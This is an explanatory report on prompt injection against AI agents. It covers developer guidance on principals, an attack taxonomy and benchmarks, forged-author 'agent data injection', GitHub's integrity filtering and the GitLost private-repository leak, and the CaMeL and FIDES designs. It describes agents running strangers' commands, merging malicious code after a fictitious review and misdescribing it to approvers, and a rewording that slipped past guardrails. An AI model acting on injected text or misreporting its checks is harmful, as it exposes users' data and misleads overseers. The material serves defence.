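Developers train their models to treat some text as instructions and the rest as material to read. Operators add their own policies, such as trusting email from colleagues but not from strangers. Tools label individual items with names and roles, such as the author of a comment. An attacker can exploit a mistake in any of these.

### What developers tell their models

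In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic distinguishes Claude's "principals", whose instructions carry weight, from everyone and everything else. The principals are Anthropic, the operator and the user. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", even when a principal supplies them.

Anthropic wants Claude to judge how reliable each input is. Claude can reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of a low-quality website. It should treat instructions in any input of this kind only as information. If an email contains an order, Claude should take that fact into account when deciding what to do, but base the decision on its principals' guidance.

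A source's reliability is therefore judged separately from its authority to give instructions. A currency feed that has been accurate every day for ten years still has no authority over whom the importer's assistant pays. The clerk may tell the assistant to pay an invoice even if they misremember when it is due.

A principal can delegate authority to a document. If the operator tells the importer's assistant to apply the payment rules in the policy folder, the assistant should follow those rules because the operator said so. Anyone who can edit the folder then gains some of the operator's authority.

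Claude may also direct other copies of itself, called subagents. In Anthropic's scheme, the subagents treat the directing copy as their operator or user, while the directing copy treats their results as information. This should protect the directing copy from a subagent that has read something malicious. But it gives a subagent little protection if the directing copy reads malicious text and repeats it as an order. Something similar may have happened in the experiment with Enron's emails, where a group of GPT-4o agents ran an attacker's program far more often than a single agent did.

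Anthropic also wants Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If part of a user's message is presented as coming from the operator, Claude should normally trust it no more than it trusts the user. Claude can be less wary when that part is a request for more caution, such as not swearing, because it would follow the same request from a user. Being less wary of requests for caution would be a poor rule for email, where a forged notice to hold all payments to a supplier is also such a request and could lose the firm a delivery.

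OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly has its models settle conflicts between instructions through a "chain of command", and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the early 2025 version, gives the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the chain of command as "fundamentally unchanged". But OpenAI's list of sources of risk, which used to put all harmful instructions under one heading, now separates manipulation by third parties from harmful instructions by users and developers. The distinction is useful because a user is responsible for a harmful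 instruction they give, but is a victim when their assistant obeys a stranger's email.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, but the two companies treat outside instructions similarly. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but it accepts that rules make a model harder to manipulate. Its guidance on instructions in documents is much like a rule.

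Either company's rule helps only if the model recognises who each passage came from. Ye and colleagues found that the model may infer the source from how the passage sounds.

### The source label

Chang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft's Security Response Center, label a source that carries an injected instruction by the trust status it has under the policy of the system around the model. So an email, document, memory, skill or message from another agent can be trusted in one system and untrusted in another. The label does not depend on whether the text is harmful.

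In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and the system treats mail from inside the organisation as trusted and mail from outside as untrusted. The same malicious instruction is therefore labelled untrusted if an outsider sends it and trusted if an employee does. A control that restricts only untrusted text would stop the outsider's instruction but let the employee's through. It would also let through an instruction from an outsider who had taken over the employee's account.

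Even when a label is correct, the agent cannot decide what to do from the label alone. If the clerk asks only for a summary of an email in which a colleague writes "please pay this today", the assistant should report the request and not make the payment. Chang and colleagues hold that any authority a trusted source has is limited by the user's task and the policies that govern it.

An untrusted label can be too restrictive. A cautious policy would label the Danish supplier's invoice untrusted, and a system that kept untrusted text from influencing anything could never pay it.

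### The other eight dimensions

The source label is one of nine dimensions in the group's taxonomy. The group included a dimension only if no other dimension captured the same distinction and changing it affected which defences would work. The table lists the other eight.

| Dimension | The two possibilities | Why a defender needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | The attack is in one input, or spread over several | A filter that checks inputs one at a time may find each harmless |
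| Visibility | The reviewer's screen shows the text, or hides it | A person can't assess text that the screen leaves out |
| Interpretability | The reviewer can read it directly, or must translate or decode it | The model may understand text that a detector or reviewer does not |
| Conditionality | It applies at once, or only if something happens | A test that doesn't meet the condition finds nothing wrong |
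| Agent state | It leaves the agent's stored state alone, or tries to change its memory, skills or settings | Removing the original text may not end the attack |
| Topic | It is unrelated to the user's task, or concerns the same subject | Related instructions are harder to tell from legitimate content |
| Intended effect | It changes which actions the agent takes, or only their details and the answer | A check on the names of tools misses a changed account number |
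| User's task | It disrupts the task, or lets the agent complete it | A correct result doesn't rule out a harmful side effect |

Some combinations of a user's request and an injected instruction defeat several checks at once. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to a supervisor, and an injected instruction adds the attacker as a second recipient. The agent makes the tool call the user expected, and the supervisor receives the right report. A check on the order of actions and a check on whether the agent finished the task would both pass, even though the attacker also received the report.

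A reviewer can assess fragmentation, interpretability and conditionality mostly from the attacker's text alone. To assess topic, effect and task completion, the reviewer also needs to know what the user asked for. The source label, visibility and changes to stored state depend on the system, so two companies that receive the same malicious email could classify it differently and both be correct.

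### Six public attacks

Chang and colleagues applied the taxonomy to six attacks that researchers had demonstrated against real systems. Five entered through sources that they classed as untrusted:

- A public issue on GitHub led an agent to copy information from private code repositories into a public one. The user had asked the agent to deal with the issue, so the harmful steps looked like part of the job.
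- A cell in a spreadsheet made an assistant leak other customers' data when the user asked about one customer. The assistant only produced text, and the program that displayed the text sent the data out.
- A PDF of set-up instructions got Claude to run a destructive command. It had refused the command in plain form but carried out a disguised version.
- The biography of Einstein planted a rule in Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory.
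- Two web pages, each with part of the attack, got the coding agent Devin to expose its files to the internet.

The sixth was the altered security skill, which they classed as trusted because the user had accepted it as a resource for the agent. The group picked the six to show different kinds of attack, so one in six is not an estimate of how often attacks come from trusted sources.

The count also depends on when someone assigns the label. Someone who looked only at a later conversation, where the rule from the Einstein biography came back from memory, might have labelled that attack's source as trusted too.

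### What benchmarks leave unspecified

Chang and colleagues then classified the attacks in nine benchmarks. They had to mark the source label as unknown in two important ones, AgentDojo and IPIArena, because neither specifies whether the system trusts the source of the injected text. AgentDojo is a widely used set of simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack. IPIArena comes from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported.

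A low attack success rate on either benchmark therefore doesn't show that an agent resists attacks from colleagues as well as it resists attacks from strangers. Sorting the existing results can't answer this either, because they don't include the system's policy. DualView was the first benchmark to focus explicitly on the source label, and it studies how malicious text can spread into trusted sources.

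A large benchmark is not necessarily a varied one. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 different attacks on an email assistant, collected through a public competition, but they all belong to four scenarios. A collection like this can test how well a defence copes with different wording, but it provides little evidence about attacks with other aims.

To look for gaps, the group checked whether the benchmarks test pairs of properties together, such as an attack that is both hidden and conditional. Nine dimensions form 36 pairs, and two possibilities for each dimension give four combinations per pair:

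36 × 2 × 2 = 144.

Nineteen of these 144 combinations (13%) appeared in no benchmark. Fifteen of those were among the 36 combinations made up entirely of less common properties, such as hidden text, conditions and attacks spread over several inputs.

These figures probably understate the problem, because a combination counts as covered if it appears in at least one benchmark, even if only in a few cases. They also cover only pairs, while the nine dimensions allow 2⁹ = 512 complete combinations. But a missing combination isn't necessarily dangerous. Chang and colleagues don't rank the properties by how hard they are to detect, since that depends on the system and its defences.

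They also built a tool that uses a language model to classify attacks, and compared its labels with human ones on 1,049 cases. The tool had particular trouble labelling topic. In one case, a user asked an agent to pay a bill, and the attacker asked for an unrelated transfer that would reveal which music service the user subscribed to. The model labelled the attack as related to the task because both involved a payment, while the human label was "unrelated".

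The tool does not assign source labels. A companion tool, used to write new attacks for a 40-case test of defences, also leaves each source's trust status fixed. More attack text would therefore not fill this gap. Filling it would require a test system with a stated trust policy.

### Reliable channels and safe content

The table gives an ordinary example of each combination of channel reliability and content safety. It is only meant to help readers understand the published schemes, none of which divides sources in quite this way.

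| | Unlikely to contain misleading instructions | Could contain any instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Good evidence of who wrote it and that nobody changed it** | A locked policy file that the finance director wrote and someone checked for hidden text | An inbox, when the message passes authentication |
| **Little evidence of either** | A numeric feed without authentication, when software passes on only the number | An open web page |

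An email authentication check such as DMARC provides evidence about an item's sender (its row) but not about its content (its column). The policy in Chang and colleagues' inbox example trusts every internal sender, so it treats good evidence about the sender as evidence about the content. An injection sent from an employee's account exploits that inference.

An owner who listed a whole inbox as trusted would likewise lose most of the protection that Maloyan and Namiot's provenance gate provides. Anthropic's rule is stricter about authority. Claude should treat instructions in any of the four examples, even those in the finance director's file, as information unless a principal has told it to follow them.

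Software can move an item from the right column to the left by discarding everything the task doesn't need, such as the notes in the currency feed. This works no matter who sent the number, so reading from a feed with weak authentication can still be safe against injection.

The number can still be false. Suppose the importer owes 87,000 Danish kroner and the true rate is 8.70 kroner to the pound, so the invoice costs £10,000. If someone changes the rate in the feed to 7.25, the assistant will report a cost of £12,000, even though it has followed no injected instruction and its arithmetic is correct. To catch the error, the firm needs to authenticate the feed better or compare it with a second one.

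The policy file belongs at the top left only while the director controls every edit. Other files in the same folder may not belong there. For example, the assistant's note on the supplier's payment terms includes some information from outside.

An email's sender field can be reliable when its body is not, so a single email belongs in more than one cell. One label for the whole email can't show this difference.

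### Forged names and records

An attacker can exploit this by making the body look like a reliable field. Choi and colleagues call the attack agent data injection. In the notation introduced for injected instructions, with A for the attacker's addition, the attack works when

LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T + A, U)).

The model responds to the attacker's text almost as it would if the tool had generated it. It mistakes outside text for a reliable fact, such as the name of the person who wrote a comment, whereas in an ordinary injection it mistakes such text for an instruction.

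Ordinary software parses structured data by exact rules that determine where one field ends and the next begins. A language model infers these boundaries from the text as a whole, so an attacker can write one comment that the model treats as two, the second apparently from someone else. The fake boundary doesn't need to match the real format exactly, which makes it hard to block by searching for a fixed pattern.

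Suppose the clerk asks the importer's assistant to follow the finance director's latest email. The assistant might mistake a stranger's message for two emails, one from the stranger and one from the director. The mail server could have authenticated the stranger's message correctly, but it never checked the director's email because that email did not exist.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks of this kind on real agents.

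| Agents | What the agent got wrong | What it then did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI | Who wrote a comment on a GitHub issue | Ran a stranger's command on the developer's computer, as though a maintainer had recommended it |
| Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI | Which of its own checks it had carried out | Merged malicious code after "reviewing" a harmless change that did not exist |
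| Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser | Which button on a web page it was about to click | Clicked one the attacker had chosen, such as a purchase button |

Anyone can comment on a public issue, so in the GitHub issue attack the developer sensibly told the agents to apply only the fix from a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project. The agents refused to run a stranger's command when it was posted under the stranger's own name, but when it was posted under a maintainer's forged name, the developer's rule led them to run it.

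Training a model to treat instructions in documents as information helps little here. The developer delegated authority to the maintainer, so an agent that follows the maintainer's advice is doing its job, but in this case it has mistaken someone else's advice for the maintainer's.

The web attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Atlas gives each page element a random identifier, which an attacker can't predict when writing a product review.

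### How often the forgeries worked

The demonstrations show that the attack is possible on these products. To measure how often it succeeds, Choi and colleagues asked six models simple questions about structured data, such as who wrote the first comment. The models returned the attacker's false data in 31% to 43% of tests on records such as emails, calendar entries and GitHub comments. On web pages, the rate ranged from 33% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

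The differences between models deserve little weight. The percentages are consistent with 67 tests on records and 15 on web pages, which would put the best and worst models on records only eight tests apart. All six models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, which may do better.

The group then added 108 attacks with forged data to AgentDojo and ran GPT-5.2 on it as an agent. For comparison, they used AgentDojo's 935 existing attacks, which contain ordinary injected instructions. Without any extra defence, the ordinary attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and the forgeries 49.1%. The table shows the results for the forgeries against several defences.

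| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% |
| A classifier that screens incoming text | 50.0% |
| A second model that compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| A plan made before the agent reads outside text | 40.7% |
| Random codes attached to the names of data fields | 28.7% |
| A policy that restricts each tool call | 22.2% |

The classifier caught 326 of the 935 ordinary attacks but none of the forgeries, because the forgeries contain no suspicious instructions. Planning in advance helped only slightly because the attacker didn't need to change the plan; the agent could take the expected steps in the expected order but with false data.

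Random codes work on the same principle as the identifiers in Atlas. When a question depended on a particular field, such as an author's name, the agent usually ignored the forgery because the attacker couldn't reproduce the code. The attacks that succeeded mostly added an item to a list. For instance, an agent that totals a list of transactions may include a false one even though its code is wrong. The method also needs data with named fields, so it can't protect free text.

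With the codes, the agent completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%, so the improvement came with little loss of usefulness. Stripping suspicious characters from outside text did more harm. In the tests on single questions, it reduced correct answers on records from 81–85% to 68–72%, because legitimate content such as web addresses and file names contains the same characters. Only the strictest version of CaMeL stopped every forgery, but it completed far fewer tasks.

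### What the person approving sees

By default, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ask the user before they run a command. In the demonstrations, the agent repeated its own mistake when it explained the command, telling the developer that a maintainer had recommended it. Choi and colleagues judge that a developer would probably approve. They did not test this on a group of developers, but the developer had asked for this kind of fix, and the explanation gave no reason for doubt.

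Similarly, the agent's reasoning made the merge of the malicious code change look like the result of a proper review. Claude in Chrome also asked for confirmation before clicking an element of the page, but its message didn't name the element or give a reason, so a user could not tell a harmful click from a useful one.

Automated warnings may not help the person much either. The second model in the table let 94 of the 108 forgeries through and referred 14 to a human, but it identified the false data as the problem in only one of those 14. In the other 13 it gave an unrelated reason, and a reviewer who checked that reason and found nothing wrong might well approve the action.

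Developers could catch the forgery by checking on GitHub who wrote the comment, or by reading the code change themselves. This is reasonable before an important change, but it loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save. A better approval screen could fetch the author's name directly from GitHub and show it beside the command, so the developer would not have to rely on the agent's reading. Software outside the model can also use the true author to decide what the agent receives, as GitHub does with labels that a gateway computes.

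Choi and colleagues reported the flaws to all four developers before submitting their paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports. Nanobrowser had not replied by July 2026.

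## GitHub's integrity levels and the GitLost leak

A GitHub repository holds a project's code. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue in a public repository to report a bug or ask for a change. Maintainers want strangers to do this, and they increasingly have an agent read the issues first.

According to *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in automated software pipelines, such an agent reads issues from anonymous users and code changes from outside contributors. It also holds an access token for the repository, can post comments that every contributor sees, and can run commands. In the fully automated set-ups the study covers, an outsider's contribution triggers the agent without a maintainer's prior approval.

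Microsoft (2026) found injection attempts in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors. One attacker put the instructions in a part of the issue that the browser doesn't display but the model receives.

### A public issue in May 2025

In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on agents connected to GitHub's official MCP server. The server lets an agent use the user's access to read issues and open pull requests (proposed changes to a project). The researchers put instructions in an issue in a public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the issues, it collected information from the user's private repositories and published it in a pull request in the public one.

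Willison pointed out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this one server supplied all three parts of his lethal trifecta. BeyondMachines, a security news site, reports that Invariant used automated scanners to find the problem. The scanners look for "toxic agent flows", in which outside text steers an agent into unintended actions.

As with EchoLeak, the agent stayed within the user's permissions but followed an outsider's text.

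### The five levels

GitHub began previewing Agentic Workflows in February 2026. Maintainers describe a job in plain English, such as sorting new issues, and an agent does it whenever a chosen event occurs in the repository. Its integrity filtering removes content from authors who aren't trusted enough before the model receives it.

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains why the filter ignores wording. Attackers can rephrase an instruction, split it across several fields or surround it with harmless text, and a filter strict enough to catch every version would also remove too much legitimate content. GitHub instead gives each item an integrity label, a machine-readable record of how trustworthy its origin is. The label depends on the author's relationship to the repository and on whether a maintainer has vetted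 the item.

GitHub defines five integrity levels. The table combines the definitions in its reference documentation with its advice on when to use each level as the minimum.

| Level | What qualifies | Suggested use as a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Pull requests that a maintainer has merged, and anything in the main version of the code, whoever wrote it | Agents that review or rewrite code |
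| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators; everything in private repositories; recognised bots; pull requests that don't come from an outside copy of a public repository | Most workflows |
| Unapproved | Content from past contributors and first-time contributors | Sorting issues from the community |
| None | Content from people new to GitHub and from accounts with no link to the repository | Spam detection |
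| Blocked | Content from accounts that the maintainers have blocked | Not available as a minimum |

GitHub calls someone new to a repository a "first-time contributor" and someone new to GitHub altogether a "first-timer". First-time contributors start at the "unapproved" integrity level, and first-timers start at "none".

Merged code ranks above an owner's comment, even if a stranger wrote the code. GitHub Next ranks it higher because a maintainer has accepted it and it can no longer change. But the level only shows that someone accepted the code. If a maintainer merges a file without noticing an instruction in it, the instruction also gets the highest level.

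The agent reaches GitHub through a gateway, a program that runs separately from the model and intercepts each request. When the agent requests the open issues, the gateway works out the integrity level of each issue GitHub returns, filters out those below the minimum and passes on the rest. It identifies each author from GitHub's records, so a false name in a comment doesn't change that comment's level.

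The model receives only the shorter list, so an agent could report that nobody has complained about a bug when several newcomers have. The gateway logs each item it removes, along with the author and the reason. GitHub Next suggests that maintainers start with a minimum integrity level of "approved", then read the log and adjust the level.

### Raising and lowering an item

Maintainers can override the level that an item starts with. They can list trusted and blocked users, and they can choose GitHub labels, the short tags that people attach to issues, to serve as approval or refusal labels. Write b for the starting level. The gateway applies the first of these rules that fits:

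1. If the author is on the blocked list, the level is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, the level is none.
3. If the author is on the trusted list or the item has an approval label, the level is max(b, approved), the higher of the two.
4. Otherwise, the level is b.

Suppose a first-time contributor reports a crash in a public repository. A maintainer reads the issue and adds an approval label. A colleague then decides the crash might be a security problem and adds a refusal label. Later, the maintainers block the contributor.

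| Event | Calculation | Effective level | Minimums that let the issue through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contributor opens the issue | b | Unapproved | Unapproved, none |
| A maintainer adds an approval label | max(unapproved, approved) | Approved | Approved, unapproved, none |
| A colleague adds a refusal label | Refusal comes before approval | None | None |
| The maintainers block the contributor | Blocking comes before everything | Blocked | No minimum |

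If the colleague had removed the refusal label before the block, the issue would have returned to approved, because the approval label was still there. A refusal label would also lower an owner's issue to none.

The approval label applies to the issue, not the specific text the maintainer read. People can edit their GitHub issues, and none of the four rules lowers an issue's integrity level after an edit, so a contributor could get a harmless issue approved and then rewrite it. A maintainer who reads only the displayed page could also approve hidden text of the kind Microsoft found.

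Maintainers can also turn on a feature that treats their emoji reactions as endorsements. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart raises an item's integrity level to "approved", and a thumbs-down or a confused face lowers it to "none". If a comment has both kinds, the disapproval takes precedence. This is quick, but people already use a thumbs-up to agree with a comment, so a maintainer could easily approve one for the agent without thinking about the agent.

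The overrides don't apply to the preparatory steps that some workflows run before the agent starts. A separate filter covers the requests those steps make to GitHub, and GitHub documents that it applies the minimum level but not the lists of users or the labels. An owner's issue with a refusal label could therefore still end up in the material a preparatory step collects for the agent.

### The rules for reading and writing

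The five levels are a simplified version of information-flow control, in which rules enforced outside the model determine which actions data with a given label may influence and where that data may go. GitHub Next uses a well-studied form of information-flow control and notes that FIDES takes a similar approach.

Every agent and every resource, such as an issue or a file, has two sets of tags. The secrecy set S records which private places the data came from. The integrity set I records how far somebody has vouched for it. For an agent a and a resource r, the rules are:

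- The agent may read r if S(r) ⊆ S(a) and I(r) ⊇ I(a).
- The agent may write to r if S(r) ⊇ S(a) and I(r) ⊆ I(a).

An agent may therefore read only secrets it is cleared for, and only text that meets its integrity minimum. It may write only to places that are cleared for every secret it can read and whose required integrity level is no higher than its own.

The levels are cumulative, so we can write them as nested sets of tags: `none` is the empty set ∅, `unapproved` is {u}, `approved` is {u, a} and `merged` is {u, a, m}. An agent with a minimum of {u, a} can read an owner's comment, which has exactly those tags, and merged code, which has one more. It can't read the first-time contributor's issue, because {u} lacks the tag `a`.

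If the maintainers lower the agent's minimum to {u}, the agent can read the issue, but under the writing rule it can no longer write to anything that requires {u, a}. This is meant to stop the agent from copying a stranger's words to a place where later readers will assume they were vetted, as happened with the saved rule in Copilot's memory.

Secrecy works in the opposite direction. Suppose the agent can read a private repository called payroll, so that S(a) = {payroll}. A public comment has S(r) = ∅, which does not contain payroll, so the agent may not post it. The rule forbids even a comment that only thanks the person who reported the bug. A team would need one agent with access to payroll and another to answer the public.

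A small program called a reference monitor compares the sets. A separate component for each service, called a guard, assigns the tags, so the monitor doesn't have to interpret them. GitHub can add Slack or the project tracker Jira by writing a new guard, without changing the monitor. But the monitor can't detect a guard's mistakes, so a badly written guard for Slack could let strangers' messages through as approved.

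### Public and private defaults

If the maintainers of a public repository don't set a minimum integrity level, GitHub sets it to `approved`. This is a sensible default because it protects people who have never heard of integrity filtering. But it also removes most of what an agent needs to read to sort issues from the public, so a team that wants such an agent has to lower the minimum or approve issues one at a time. Lowering it to `unapproved` still excludes complete strangers, but an attacker could qualify by getting a small, useful correction merged.

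In private repositories, GitHub applies no filter automatically, and every item counts as approved. If a team set the minimum to approved in its private repository, the filter would therefore remove only items with refusal labels and those from blocked users.

GitHub's reason is that only collaborators can access a private repository. This restriction is good evidence of who posted an item but weaker evidence of who wrote its text. Staff paste customers' complaints into private issues, and some companies use software that turns every support email into a private issue. The small importer's policy folder would have the same problem under this rule, because the note repeating the timber supplier's statement about bank details would count as approved.

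### Safe outputs

Integrity filtering controls what the agent reads, and a system called safe outputs, described in GitHub's *Under the hood*, controls what it writes. The designers assumed that an agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't and would misuse the channels it has.

The agent can only propose changes on GitHub, such as a comment or a pull request, and each proposal waits until the agent has finished. Ordinary software then checks whether the maintainers allowed that kind of change and whether the agent has exceeded a limit, for example three pull requests per run. It also removes secrets, such as passwords, and unwanted content, such as web addresses. A separate job with write permission then makes the remaining changes.

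The agent also runs behind a firewall and never holds the passwords for the services it uses. Together, these measures would make it hard to send data out the way EchoLeak did, but they offer less protection when the attacker only needs the agent to write an ordinary comment.

### What the agent published in GitLost

Sasi Levi, who leads research at Noma, disclosed such an attack in *GitLost* on 6 July 2026. Noma also found ContextCrush. The test used Noma's own repositories, some public and one private, and a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the other repositories, including the private one.

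The issue looked like a routine message from a sales executive who had just met a customer. Its requests included one for the contents of a file in the private repository. The agent fetched the README, the file that introduces a project, from a public repository and from the private one, and posted both in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the issue targeted a third repository, which was public and had no README.

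The private README contained only a few descriptive words, so the comment revealed nothing valuable. But an attacker could have asked for any other file the agent's token gave it access to.

Levi reports that GitHub had guardrails against this, but that after repeated attempts a small change in wording got past them. Accounts differ on which guardrail failed. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the earlier refusals to GitHub Copilot. MCP Directory's *GitLost* examined the workflow files that Noma published and found that the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It blames a separate job that scans proposed output for suspicious content. Levi says the model reframed its answer instead of refusing, which sounds more like a failure of the model's own training.

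### Whether the filter applied

The files that MCP Directory examined show a fairly cautious set-up. The declared permissions were read-only and covered only the workflow's own repository, and the only change the agent could propose was a comment. The agent's access to the private repository came from a separate token that the researchers had supplied.

The files also include the integrity filter, but they don't show which minimum level applied, because the software fills in that value when the workflow runs. If it was the public default of approved, an issue opened by one of Noma's own accounts in a repository that Noma owned would have counted as approved and passed, but a stranger's issue would normally have fallen below the minimum.

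With the default in force, the gateway should remove a stranger's issue when the agent requests it. Opening an issue and waiting, which Noma says was all an attacker had to do, would then work only with a lower minimum, a maintainer's approval, or a workflow that puts the issue's text into the prompt without going through the gateway. A lower minimum is quite likely in practice, because a team that wants an agent to answer the public has to let their issues through.

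Once the agent had accepted the request, the filter could not have protected the private README. Everything in a private repository counts as approved, so the file met any minimum integrity level up to "approved". Integrity labels indicate whether text is fit to influence the agent, not whether it is confidential, so the filter lets through a confidential file written by an employee.

Safe outputs didn't stop the leak either. The agent posted a comment, which the maintainers had allowed it to do, and MCP Directory found that the rule for writing accepted any content. A README contains no password for a scanner to remove. GitHub was not enforcing the secrecy half of the writing rule, which would have stopped the comment because it bars an agent with clearance for a private repository from writing to a public page.

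### Vulnerability or misconfiguration

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability, as does SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. The argument for calling it critical is that someone with no password or relationship to the organisation could obtain private data, and that GitHub's protections against this attack failed.

Expert Insights calls the workflow misconfigured because it combined broad read access with permission to comment in public. Several developers made the same argument under Noma's published issue, which MCP Directory quotes. The researchers created a token, gave it access to private repositories and handed it to an agent that answers strangers. GitHub's documentation already told users to limit access to the repositories a workflow needs. On this view, GitHub can't prevent a customer from granting too much access.

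MCP Directory replies that every demonstration has to set up the conditions it tests, and that the useful question is how many organisations have set up the same conditions by accident. It expects some have, since one token for the whole organisation is more convenient than one for each repository, but it has no count. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), says that keeping code in a private repository was enough to protect it only while every reader was a human employee.

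The developers are right about the cause of this leak. Without the broad token, the agent could not have opened the private file, however persuasive the issue was. But the product also had enough information to detect that an agent with access to a private repository was about to post on a public page, and GitHub Next had already described a rule that forbids this. GitLost is probably best described as an unsafe configuration that the product could have blocked.

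One Hacker News commenter, also quoted by MCP Directory, proposed a simpler principle, that an agent answering a member of the public should have no permissions that the person lacks. Even if the agent followed every instruction in the issue, it would then reveal nothing that the issue's author couldn't already read. The principle doesn't suit an agent that needs private code to diagnose a public bug. A team using one would need a person to review the agent's answer before it is posted publicly.

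GitHub knew of the findings before Noma published them. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but that GitHub had not added it and did not respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site. MCP Directory found no code fix and no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities at the time. None of the reports describes a real organisation that lost data this way.

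### Limits that GitHub names, and the October release

GitHub Next names two limits of integrity filtering. One is that the filter could not prevent leaks between repositories, because the system tracked secrecy but did not enforce it when the group described the design. The group planned, without giving a date, to add enforcement and extend it to other services, so that an agent that reads a private Slack channel, for example, could not copy the messages into a public issue.

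The other limit is that the levels depend on maintainers' accounts being secure. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and posts malicious comments, the gateway labels them approved, just as DMARC passes email from a hijacked mailbox. The attacker could also attach approval labels to other people's issues. Adding the account to the blocked list would remove its comments from then on, but someone has to notice the takeover first. Until then, the firewall, agent isolation and safe outputs limit the damage.

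GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October 2026. According to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026), the release covers the Free, Team and Enterprise plans and every repository on github.com, which lets many more teams connect an agent to public issues.

The released version keeps the agent read-only by default and puts writing in separate jobs with their own permissions. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that these protections don't cover a workflow if a team gives it direct write permission or adds custom jobs. A team that does either can bypass the checks on the agent's output without changing its integrity settings.

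## CaMeL and FIDES: keeping outside text away from decisions

In GitLost, a single model read the stranger's issue, fetched the private file and wrote the public comment. Designers can instead split the work between two models, so that the one choosing the actions never reads the stranger's text. Willison described this design in 2023 and called it the dual-LLM pattern. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, build on it.

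### A planner and a reader

The planner receives the user's request and can call tools. The reader receives outside text but cannot call tools, and can only return values such as a date, an amount or a summary. Ordinary software stores each value under a name. The planner works with the name, and the software fills in the value when the action runs.

Suppose an email to the small importer contains an instruction to forward every other supplier's invoice to the sender. Only the reader receives this instruction, and the reader can't send mail. The planner can, but it has read only the clerk's request. The email can therefore at most make the reader return something false.

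A false value can still cause harm. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, points out that separating the two models protects the choice of action but not the data the action uses. CaMeL and FIDES therefore also label every value and check the labels before a tool runs.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its planner turns the user's request into a short program, in a restricted form of the Python language, before any outside text comes in. For the clerk's invoice, a simplified program might be:

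```
email   = find_email(sender = "Danish timber supplier", topic = "invoice")
invoice = ask_reader(email, "amount, due date, account number")
prepare_payment(invoice.account, invoice.amount, invoice.due_date)
```

A program called an interpreter runs these lines, calls the tools and passes the email to the reader. It tags each value with its sources and the people who may see it. Before every tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

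The table traces what an attacker who controls the invoice email could achieve.

| What the attacker adds to the email | What happens | What determines the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An order to make a second payment | No second payment | The program has only one payment line |
| An order to send out other suppliers' invoices | Nothing leaves the firm | The program has no such step, and the reader has no tools |
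| A false account number | The reader extracts it, and the payment goes to the attacker | The policy on where account numbers may come from |
| An inflated amount | The firm overpays | The policy on amounts, if there is one |

The last two attacks need no instruction at all. The reader was asked for the account number in the email and returned it correctly.

A policy can stop the false account number by accepting only numbers from the firm's own supplier register. The planner would then have to look up the number in the register and take only the amount and due date from the invoice. If the Danish supplier does change banks, someone has to update the register first, which is reasonable to ask of an accounts department.

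But a policy that rejected every value from outside mail would also reject the amount, and the firm could never pay an invoice. Somebody therefore has to decide which sources are acceptable for each argument of each tool, because CaMeL can't make those decisions, although it enforces them reliably.

### FIDES: labels that combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a planner from Microsoft that works one step at a time, like an ordinary agent. It can look at some results before choosing its next action, so it relies less than CaMeL on a complete plan written in advance and more on its labels.

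Each piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which is the set of people allowed to read it. When the agent derives something from two pieces of data x and y, the labels combine as follows:

integrity(x, y) = T only if both x and y are T, and otherwise U

audience(x, y) = audience(x) ∩ audience(y).

Suppose the clerk, the finance director and the supplier may all read the invoice, but only the clerk and the director may read the firm's payment ledger. A message based on both documents is untrusted because the invoice is untrusted. Only the clerk and the director may read the message, even though the supplier wrote the invoice.

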